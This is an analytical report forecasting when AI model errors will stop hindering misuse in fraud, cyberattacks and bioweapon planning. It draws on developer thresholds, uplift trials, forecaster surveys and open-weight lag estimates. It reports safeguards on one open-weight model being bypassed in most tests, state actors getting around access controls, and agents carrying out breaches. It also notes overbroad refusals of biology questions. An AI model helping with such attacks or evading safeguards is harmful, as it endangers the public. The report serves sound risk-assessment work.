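Developers have to decide how much danger a model's test scores indicate. Luca Righetti, later a senior author on the Active Site trial, proposed a method for this in the GovAI report whose six-factor chain appeared earlier. The method begins by defining dangerous ability in terms a trial could measure. AI crosses his threshold if it enables an additional ten in 100 science graduates to do the necessary laboratory work and an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

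He then considers three groups: biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. For each group, he estimates how many people there are, what share could do the laboratory work, what share could carry out an attack without being stopped, and what share would try in a given year. Finally, he multiplies by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and by the likely number of deaths. Doing this with and without AI gives an estimate of the added risk from lone attackers:

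| Righetti's estimate | Without AI assistance | With AI past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the people AI makes capable are less likely to attempt an attack than the biologists who were already capable. He also assumes that AI doubles the share of science graduates who would attempt one. The additional 12,000 expected deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion in damage, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

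Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, somewhat below Righetti's. The ranges are very wide. Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%, so a developer can't use the method to determine whether the danger is small or very large. The least certain factor is probably how many people would try, which no test of a model can measure.

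Forecasters of the accidental barrier can use the first step of the chain without most of the others. That step defines "significantly help" as a gain of ten percentage points, which researchers can test for. For the three core tasks in the Active Site trial, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from ten points worse with AI to seven points better, so a ten-point gain is unlikely. By this standard, the models of mid-2025 had probably not crossed the threshold, at least for novices with eight weeks to work, though a persistent attacker might have longer.

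### Too early or too late?

Critics who think the designations overstated the danger can note that none of the developers claimed to have shown that a threshold had been crossed. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests provided no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. The tests covered only some of the obstacles and barely assessed manual skill or access to a laboratory. Another objection is that models only repeat what people could find with a search engine. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI addressed this objection when he announced the designation. The results for ChatGPT agent give it some support, because the model improved most on questions that required extensive searching. But novices find it hard to gather scattered information, so a model that does this well still helps them.

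Precaution also hinders people with legitimate questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Anthropic's service to switch from Fable 5 to an older model. If the newer model has not crossed the threshold, these switches inconvenience students and researchers for little benefit.

The opposite complaint is that the designations came late. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that the agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without the designation. If the agent needed the extra protections, o3 may well have needed them too. OpenAI's argument about small steps explains why it had to draw a line somewhere, but gives no reason for drawing it between these two models.

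The tests were also weak and hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't publish the marking scheme for its planning trial, and a few different participants could have put the result on either side of the company's threshold. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a positive result brings delays and restrictions. They would put more trust in tests by government institutes and other third parties. The results could have understated the danger, but a small trial could just as easily have exaggerated it.

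Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A developer deciding on safeguards should act on a modest chance of catastrophe, and on that basis Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision largely justified. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. A forecaster, however, needs to know when the chance passed 50%, and these judgments do not establish that.

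### From "cannot rule out" to "treated as having"

In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeated the statement that it had no definitive evidence. Google's position was, if anything, more reassuring a year after its 2025 alert. In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company had not yet reached a critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

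Anthropic has come closest to a positive finding, but its wording remains careful. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, still with ASL-3 protections. In April, it wrote of Claude Mythos Preview that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the threshold, although this one might save even experts substantial time. In June, it said that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having the abilities in question. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models this way and that the new model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an online essay, describes the June card as stating that Mythos 5 meets the threshold, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

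The evidence for Mythos 5.1 would have looked stronger under Anthropic's 2025 rules. The model scored 81% and 87% on the two long virology tasks. In 2025, Anthropic treated any score above 80% as showing that a model had reached the threshold, but it now calls such a score "notable".

Anthropic has also rewritten the thresholds. The log that Anthropic keeps of changes to its policy lists a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 and a further revision in May. The threshold for novices now covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The 2025 policy referred to obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon, while the new wording requires help to create or obtain one *and* deploy it, which adds a stage where errors can stop the user. (Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 had already used "and", so the practical change may be small.)

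Anthropic changed its higher threshold, for novel weapons, much more. In April 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help. It said this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. Since May, a model has had to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such projects to meet the threshold. The change could be seen as clarifying a badly worded rule or as moving a threshold that models had reached. A forecast about "Anthropic's threshold" can't be scored unless it names the version of the policy.

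Anthropic's main reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the new threshold include weak original ideas, poor judgment and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this conclusion rests mostly on people's assessments of the model rather than on automated tests. Such assessments are slow and subjective but provide the best information on the errors.

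For example, when people tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1, its answers presented guesses as figures and included calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten. The answers also described practical obstacles as no problem, and the plans changed readily when users objected. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of the errors, while others built on them. So errors still hindered novices more than experts in 2026, even with a model that Anthropic treated as past its threshold for novices. Some of these results may overstate the problem, because Anthropic tested a version without safeguards, which may make such mistakes more often than the public version.

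Anthropic will probably never announce when a model crossed the novice threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, the answer has little practical effect, and Anthropic says it may spend less time on the question in such cases. A forecaster who waits for a developer to replace "cannot rule out" with "has crossed" could therefore still be waiting long after model errors have stopped hindering novices.

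Counts of fatal errors would be more useful, and Anthropic has published some. *Section 2*, an online summary of its card for Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model in a virology planning trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. If errors occurred independently, the share of plans with none would have risen from about one in 700 to one in 70, so nearly every plan would still fail. This estimate is crude, because good planners probably make far fewer errors than bad ones, but the same count for each new model would show how quickly errors were becoming less of an obstacle to misuse.

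## How earlier forecasts have fared

No developer has given a date when model errors will stop hindering misuse, and no earlier forecast of this seems to exist. But people have predicted how many novices would succeed at laboratory work with AI help, and when models would match specialists on a hard test. Some of those predictions can now be checked, and their errors suggest how to improve a new forecast.

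### Predictions of the Active Site trial

In August 2025, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions about its trial with novices before the results came in. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The main question was what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

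| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high for bad luck to explain. If the true rate had been 16%, there would have been less than a 1% chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people.

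The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated the novices. They expected more than four times as many successes without AI as there were, perhaps because after years in laboratories they had forgotten how hard the work was at first. The ratio between their forecasts with and without AI was 1.3, almost the same as the trial's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks.

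Respondents also had to predict success on several tasks at once, which magnifies errors on each task. If the three tasks were equally hard and independent, the forecast 27% chance of completing them all would mean about 65% for each, and the actual 5.2% would mean about 37%. Being off by less than a factor of two on each task would make the combined forecast off by a factor of five.

The order of the groups is less certain than the table suggests. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was significant at the 0.05 level, though the order stayed the same in more than 75% of their resamples of the data. The survey is weak evidence for trusting superforecasters over specialists.

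Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered a second one, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They again estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six respondents lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

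Respondents also forecast the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a 2026 repeat instead found a fivefold uplift (25% succeeding with AI and 5% without it), their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

Scoring the outbreak estimates won't reveal much, since 2028 will probably pass without such an outbreak whether the true chance is 0.2% or 0.7%. The predictions for the repeat trial are easier to test. Half of the respondents gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a range so narrow that only one possible result in a trial with 77 AI users, five successes, falls inside it. The respondents' close agreement doesn't show that they are right, because they had all just seen the same result and the same forecasts.

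### When AI would match virologists

An earlier survey was wrong in the other direction. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

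The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second level in its survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

If a model reaches a level within months of a survey, earlier models were probably already close. So the respondents may have misjudged what models could already do, as well as how fast they would improve. Testing the models available at the time before the survey would have prevented much of that error.

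Forecasters also seem to have worried much less about AI passing the virology test once it had happened than when they imagined it. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test by early 2026. AI did so, yet respondents to the later survey still gave a baseline of 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys had different groups of respondents and defined an outbreak differently, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result.

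Forecasters seem to have a steadier view of the risk when novices succeed in a laboratory than when a model does well on a test. The experts in the earlier survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. They thought stronger protection against jailbreaks, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would bring it back to 0.4%. In the later survey, the median forecast was 1.3% if half of the participants completed Active Site's core tasks.

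### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

Forecasts of software ability cover shorter periods and are easier to check. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case growth had sped up.

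Her forecast looked too low within weeks. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out. Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, METR had credited GPT-6 Astra with tasks of about 40 hours.

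A result of 40 hours is 1.7 times her median forecast, or about three months ahead of it at one doubling every 131 days. The result is at the edge of the range she had given, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see results that high about one time in five. The error may still grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in the autumn.

Her second forecast could turn out too high. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of December. METR considered even Mythos 5 "roughly on-trend", so a forecaster following the recent trend did not need to add a jump on top of it.

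Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Doubling every 135 days from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 gives a horizon of about 38 hours by the end of 2026. That would have been a better forecast than Cotra's, although GPT-6 Astra reached that horizon almost four months sooner.

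### Does the pattern hold?

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate how quickly models improve on tests and overestimate how much the improvement helps novices. But there are only three cases, and if every forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, all three errors would fit that pattern by chance one time in eight. The 77 respondents don't make the sample much larger, because they were all predicting the same trial.

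Other forecasts overestimated progress. In December 2024, Cotra predicted model scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and nearly all her predictions were too high. But she underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion a year for the leading AI companies when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. She suspects that part of this error came from a wrong starting figure. Revenue reflects how useful paying customers find the models, though it doesn't measure how much the models help novices. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours at that point.

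Cotra's other benchmark forecast for 2026 has done well so far. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests, to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and according to Hong, two newer models have since moved to the top of the index.

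The move towards earlier dates at other organisations adds less support than it seems to. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. One forecaster moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague made a similar change. Their reasons included METR's new task set and its results for Opus 4.6, which also changed Cotra's mind, so the revisions rest largely on the same evidence. Revising a forecast also doesn't show that the original was wrong.

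Long-range forecasts are also hard to judge early. If an expert predicts that something will happen in 2035, the years before then can only show that the date was too late. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about 13 abilities, and those that arrived early were the first it could score. Any that arrive later than expected won't count against the experts until the 2030s. Forecasters are also more likely to write about a surprise than about a prediction that came true.

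The evidence for the first half of the pattern is therefore strongest for experts guessing many years ahead about models they may not have tested. It is much weaker for people who follow AI closely and extrapolate a measured trend a year ahead. They have erred in both directions, and Cotra was off by only months.

The second half depends on a single trial, which clearly shows that respondents overestimated how many novices would succeed. It is less clear that they overestimated how much AI would help. For the core tasks, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by between 0.69 and 2.35. The respondents' overall ratio of 2.3 is just inside that interval, and the superforecasters' ratio of 2 is well inside it. The respondents' forecasts look worse in percentage points, because their medians imply a gain of 15 points and the results make a gain of more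 than about seven unlikely.

The trial may also have understated what determined people could do with the same models. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well and that 40% never uploaded an image. Outside developers might need months to build tools that get more out of a new model. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

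### What the recount changes

The later recount of the laboratory notebooks doesn't make the forecasts any more accurate, because respondents were predicting the result of the trial, which was still 5.2%. By the earlier rough calculation, better plans for the assembly task would have raised that result to about 11%. That would close only about six points of the 22-point gap between the median forecast and the result, and about half of the superforecasters' 11-point gap.

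But the recount changes the likely reason for the error, and so how long the error should last. If respondents overestimated how much any written advice can help a beginner, they would make the same mistake about the models of 2028. If they overestimated how well mid-2025 models answered badly written questions, the mistake should shrink as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, which supports the second explanation. But many people with a workable plan failed too, so the first explanation probably accounts for part of the error.

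Respondents made their forecasts for 2026 and 2030 months before the recount appeared, and they may have overcorrected. Their median forecast for 2030 was 11%, about what the rough calculation gives for the 2025 participants with a single decision corrected. If 2026 models get that decision right, a repeat of the trial could reach the 2030 forecast several years early, although the calculation was generous.

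### How to correct a new forecast

Forecasters should correct their predictions of test scores separately from their predictions of practical results. Forecasts of test scores and time horizons should start from a fresh measurement of the best current model and extrapolate the pace of the last year or two. The historical average pace would have been too slow for 2026, but adding extra acceleration after each surprise is also risky, as Cotra's second forecast may show.

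Forecasts for novices should start from the success rates that Active Site measured. Respondents disagreed widely about how many beginners would succeed with only the internet, and the trial has largely settled that for these tasks. A forecaster can then ask which mistakes stopped people last time, check whether current models still make them, and assume that failures of manual skill will persist. For a repeat with 2026 models, this approach suggests a success rate somewhat above the survey's 7%, though probably not above 11%. The last forecast was five times too high, but dividing every new one by five would count the old error about novices again and wrongly assume that newer models still give the advice of mid-2025.

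The delay between a model passing a test and helping novices needs its own estimate, with a wide range. o3 matched the top virologists in April 2025, but novices who could use it were still failing that August, so the delay was at least four months. No published trial since then sets an upper limit, and the delay could differ for each kind of project.

Righetti recommends recording predictions before a trial's results are available, as the Active Site team did. Predictions about the accidental barrier should include the share of failures that wrong advice will cause. Parry and colleagues report no such forecast, so nobody knows how well forecasters can predict this share.

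## Turning the evidence into dates

Forecasters can turn the evidence into dates in six steps:

1. Pick the misuse, the user and the model.
2. List the steps where the model's advice matters, leaving out those where a mistake costs nothing.
3. Estimate how often the model errs on such a step today, and what share of its errors the model or the user catches in time.
4. Choose how fast the error rate will fall.
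5. Multiply by the chance of getting through the steps that AI cannot help with.
6. Repeat the calculation with higher and lower values, and report the range of dates.

Choosing a rate of improvement takes the most judgment. METR's time horizons double about every 131 days, which means errors per hour of work halve about every four months if failures are spread evenly over a task. Scores on the Remote Labor Index fit a halving about every six months. On AA-Omniscience, the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's models fell from 49% for GPT-5 to about 19% for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later. That rate is a halving about every nine months, though some of the drop came from guessing less.

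### An illustrative example

Suppose a project has 20 steps, the model gets 10% of them wrong in December 2026, and this error rate halves every eight months. These numbers are invented.

For a 50% chance that its advice is correct at every step, the model can err on no more than 3.4% of steps. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 3.4% takes about one and a half halvings, or 12 months, which gives a date of December 2027. If the model or its user catches half of the errors, an error rate of 6.6% is low enough, and reaching it takes only about five months. But if the hands-on work succeeds 40% of the time, a 50% chance of fully correct advice still gives only a 20% chance of overall success.

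Call this the *halfway date*. Errors still spoil half of all attempts, so the accidental barrier has weakened but not ended. The earlier sample forecast was stricter and allowed wrong advice to account for no more than one failure in ten. If we count every failure that involved wrong advice, the advice has to be right throughout about 94% of the time. With half of the errors caught, that takes 32 months, until August 2029. Call this the *end date*. (The sample forecast also required 30 successes in 100, which this project reaches after 15 months.)

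The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the version in which the model or user catches half of the errors.

| Change | Months to halfway date | Months to end date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 32 |
| 10 steps | already passed | 24 |
| 40 steps | 13 | 40 |
| 5% of steps wrong today | already passed | 24 |
| 20% of steps wrong today | 13 | 40 |
| No errors caught | 12 | 40 |
| Nine in ten errors caught | already passed | 13 |
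| Error rate halves every 4 months | 2 | 16 |
| Error rate halves every 16 months | 10 | 63 |
| Hands-on work succeeds 10% of the time | 5 | 27 |
| Hands-on work succeeds 80% of the time | 5 | 44 |

The end date depends most on the rate of improvement, shifting by almost four years between the fastest and slowest values. Varying the detection rate shifts it by a little over two years, and miscounting the steps by a factor of two shifts it by only eight months. Forecasters should therefore spend less effort on perfecting the list of steps and more on measuring how quickly errors decline and how many get caught.

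When most attempts fail at the bench anyway, wrong advice accounts for a smaller share of the failures, which makes the end date earlier. An early end date may therefore mean only that something else is stopping people, so forecasters should always report the overall success rate with it.

### Fraud and persuasion

A fraudster who sends a thousand messages loses little if a hundred of them are clumsy. He can check messages before sending them, and the next target never sees the ones that failed. The scam takes few steps, and hardly any of them would ruin it if done badly.

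The evidence from 2026 fits this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in experiments AI-generated text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Many tools for making fake images, voices and video are cheap or free and "require no technical expertise", according to a passage from the same report quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users, one of the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

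This evidence doesn't show how common AI-assisted fraud is, and the safety report found little systematic data on it. The report described real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not widespread. Its rarity isn't evidence that AI errors are limiting it, since propagandists also need to reach an audience.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suitable method for direct measurement. It ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models, using scenarios with three kinds of fraudster: individuals without technical skills, individuals with them, and organised groups. The scoring, developed with law-enforcement experts, covered whether a fraudster could use the output directly and whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search. A forecaster could track the share of directly usable answers across model generations, as long as the test separates unusable answers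 from refusals.

For ordinary scams and propaganda, the halfway date and the end date had probably both passed before 2026, for closed and open-weight models. The exception may be a long deception aimed at one wealthy victim, which is more like a 20-step project than a mass mailing because a single contradiction can expose the fraud.

### Attacks on computer systems

Errors still hindered autonomous attacks at the start of 2026. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the safety report found that agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

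By July, the best models could complete a 32-step test on a simulated company network, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) The test would take a human expert about 20 hours. The most capable closed models finished it in six or seven of their ten attempts, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in one of ten.

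By the formula for long plans, those results imply a failure rate of about 1.3% per step for the best closed models and 7% for Kimi K3, not counting errors the models caught themselves. The formula fits the results only roughly. At 7% per step, Kimi K3 should have reached step 12 on average, but it reached step 17, probably because a few steps are much harder than the rest.

Retries make the weaker model more dangerous than its success rate on a single attempt would imply. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by the best closed models. Retrying works only where failures go unnoticed, and the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The network was also deliberately built with a route to the goal.

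Evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion. In Magnus's (2026) summary of Anthropic's cases, *Anthropic's Misuse Report, Condensed to 117 Findings*, agents increasingly carried out the technical work, while people chose the targets, decided how to make money and reviewed important outputs. In one breach that exposed about 200 organisations, agents did nearly all the work. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports the company's view that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills. No cyberattack in the report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. However, Anthropic selected the most notable cases, which probably exclude attacks that failed because of a model's mistake. Attackers also still review outputs, which suggests that they expect errors.

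*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) forecasts that between 2026 and 2028 existing tactics will get faster and cheaper, and that small criminals will not all become advanced hackers, but many will buy services in which AI does part of the work. Such services could bring forward the date when errors stop hindering misuse, because the seller can find and fix the errors once for all customers. A novice using the service then gets the benefit of an error detection rate closer to an expert's.

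For weakly defended networks, the best closed models had therefore passed the halfway date by July 2026. To reach the end date, when 94% of attempts are free of fatal errors, their failure rate would have to halve another 2.7 times. If each halving takes four to eight months, they would get there between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

Dates for well-defended networks are harder to estimate because nobody has published a comparable test with active defenders. If defenders make each step four times as likely to fail, which is only a guess, the halfway date falls between December 2026 and June 2027, and the end date falls between early 2028 and autumn 2029.

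### Biological weapons

Biological laboratory work has many steps and slow feedback, and the user often can't tell what went wrong. In the Active Site trial, about half of the AI users who requested materials for one task finished with an unworkable plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, still describes the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

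Real cases so far add little to these forecasts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential instances of its models supporting biological weapons development. Anthropic did not regard them as evidence that biological threats were imminent, and associated them with state actors who routinely get around its access controls. Such users probably have trained staff and laboratories, so errors hinder them least. The article also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Their answers concern overall risk, so they can't be converted into an error rate.

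The most useful starting point is Anthropic's count of critical errors in virology plans, which averaged 4.3 for people using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If errors are independent, half of all plans will have no critical errors when the average falls to 0.7, which takes 2.6 halvings. Reaching 94% requires an average of about 0.06, which takes six halvings.

| Average number of critical errors halves every | Halfway date | End date |
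|---|---|---|
| 4 months | early 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 8 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 12 months | late 2028 | spring 2032 |

The count had fallen from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 about two months earlier, a rate that would halve it about every three months. But that is a single comparison, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, so a halving time of four months seems fast enough for the early end of the range.

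The table leaves out two corrections because neither has been measured well. Novices would probably make more critical errors than the people in such trials, and twice as many would delay each date by one halving time. But reviewers count every critical error on paper, including some that a user would notice in practice. If users caught half of the critical errors, each date would come forward by one halving time.

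These dates apply only to plans. They don't account for the manual work, the materials or the risk of discovery, so the overall chance of success could remain very low after the end date, especially if tacit knowledge is the main obstacle.

### How far behind open-weight models are

All the dates so far are for the best closed models, tested without their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. From the closed-model date, preventing misuse therefore depends mainly on designed safeguards, and from the open-weight date there may be nothing left within AI to stop a user.

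In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong abilities in building cyberattacks autonomously. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks only five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never got past those of the Claude models. Anthropic, which published the study, competes with Z.ai, but CAISI found a similar weakness in an earlier version, GLM-5.2, which blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

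Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the ability and the method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI found it five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for GLM-5.3.

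Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cybersecurity through most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months on METR's tasks and finds that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's own recent trend for the best models is faster, with a doubling time of 131 days. Using that figure for closed models, catching up would take nearly three years.

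Other figures show no narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI measured four months for January to May 2026. In June, the AI company Doubleword drew a trend line in its post *Prediction* and named 3 December 2026 as the day a frontier open model would appear. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Doubleword's average lag over 18 benchmarks had been flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown.

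In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its general index, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The change of tests caused the jump, which suggests that the old tests overstated open models' abilities, perhaps because more of the questions were public. The jump isn't evidence that open models lost ground that month. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot didn't release its weights until eight days later. Counting only models whose weights were already out, the gap was 26 points. On scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best closed model 63%.

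The evidence for a steady lag is somewhat better than the evidence for a shrinking one, because the narrowing appears mainly in coding and cybersecurity. A reasonable allowance is four to eight months for attacks on computer systems and six to 12 months for biology, where the scientific results suggest a longer delay. Adding these to the closed dates gives the following forecast:

| Misuse | Halfway date, closed | Halfway date, open-weight | End date, closed | End date, open-weight |
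|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud and persuasion | before 2026 | before 2026 | before 2026 | before 2026 |
| Attacks on weakly defended networks | by July 2026 | late 2026 to spring 2027 | mid-2027 to spring 2028 | late 2027 to early 2029 |
| Attacks on well-defended networks | end of 2026 to mid-2027 | spring 2027 to early 2028 | early 2028 to autumn 2029 | mid-2028 to spring 2030 |
| Biological weapons (plans only) | early 2027 to late 2028 | late 2027 to late 2029 | spring 2028 to spring 2032 | late 2028 to spring 2033 |

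The ranges cover different rates of improvement and different lags but not mistakes in the starting figures, so the true uncertainty is wider, especially for well-defended networks and biology.

### What should move the forecast

A new observation shifts the forecast date by the number of halvings it adds or removes, multiplied by the halving time. The shifts below for biology assume a halving every eight months.

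| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Virology plans average 0.75 critical errors in April 2027, half the expected 1.5 | Biology: 8 months earlier |
| They average 3, twice the expected number | Biology: 8 months later |
| In a repeat of the Active Site task with late-2026 models, 10% of plans are unworkable | Biology: end date 12 months earlier |
| In the same repeat, more than 40% are unworkable | Biology: end date at least two years later |
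| Novices and models together catch nine in ten critical errors in a physical project | Biology: about two years earlier |
| The best models of July 2026 complete half of their attacks on a network with active defenders | Well-defended networks: 5 to 11 months earlier |
| They complete one in a hundred | Well-defended networks: 5 to 11 months later |
| Chinese developers stop releasing weights | Open-weight dates: about 3 months later |
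| Open-weight models trail closed ones by only 3 months on scientific tasks | Biology, open-weight dates: 3 to 9 months earlier |

The repeat of the Active Site task would be the most informative because it would measure novices' plans directly. A fall from 52% to 10% in about 17 months would mean that errors had halved roughly every six months. The shift for Chinese developers is the difference between Raschka's two lags, and it assumes that American companies keep releasing weights at their present pace.

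These shifts shouldn't be added together when they come from the same model. A model that makes fewer errors in plans will probably also give novices better advice in a trial, so adding both shifts in full would count the same improvement twice.

Some news should change the forecast little or not at all. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety testing, which moved the open-weight date by the same amount. A developer's precautionary designation mainly shows how much risk the developer will accept. A record score that fits the existing trend is already accounted for in the forecast.

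### Why the barrier could end sooner

These dates may be too late, because the calculation assumes that the model only gives advice and the novice does everything else. Agents are taking over some of that work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised biological software, which could lower the expertise a user needs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that planning software and tools can make a model more capable than it is alone. Error rates measured today may therefore overstate the errors that a user with a better set-up would face.

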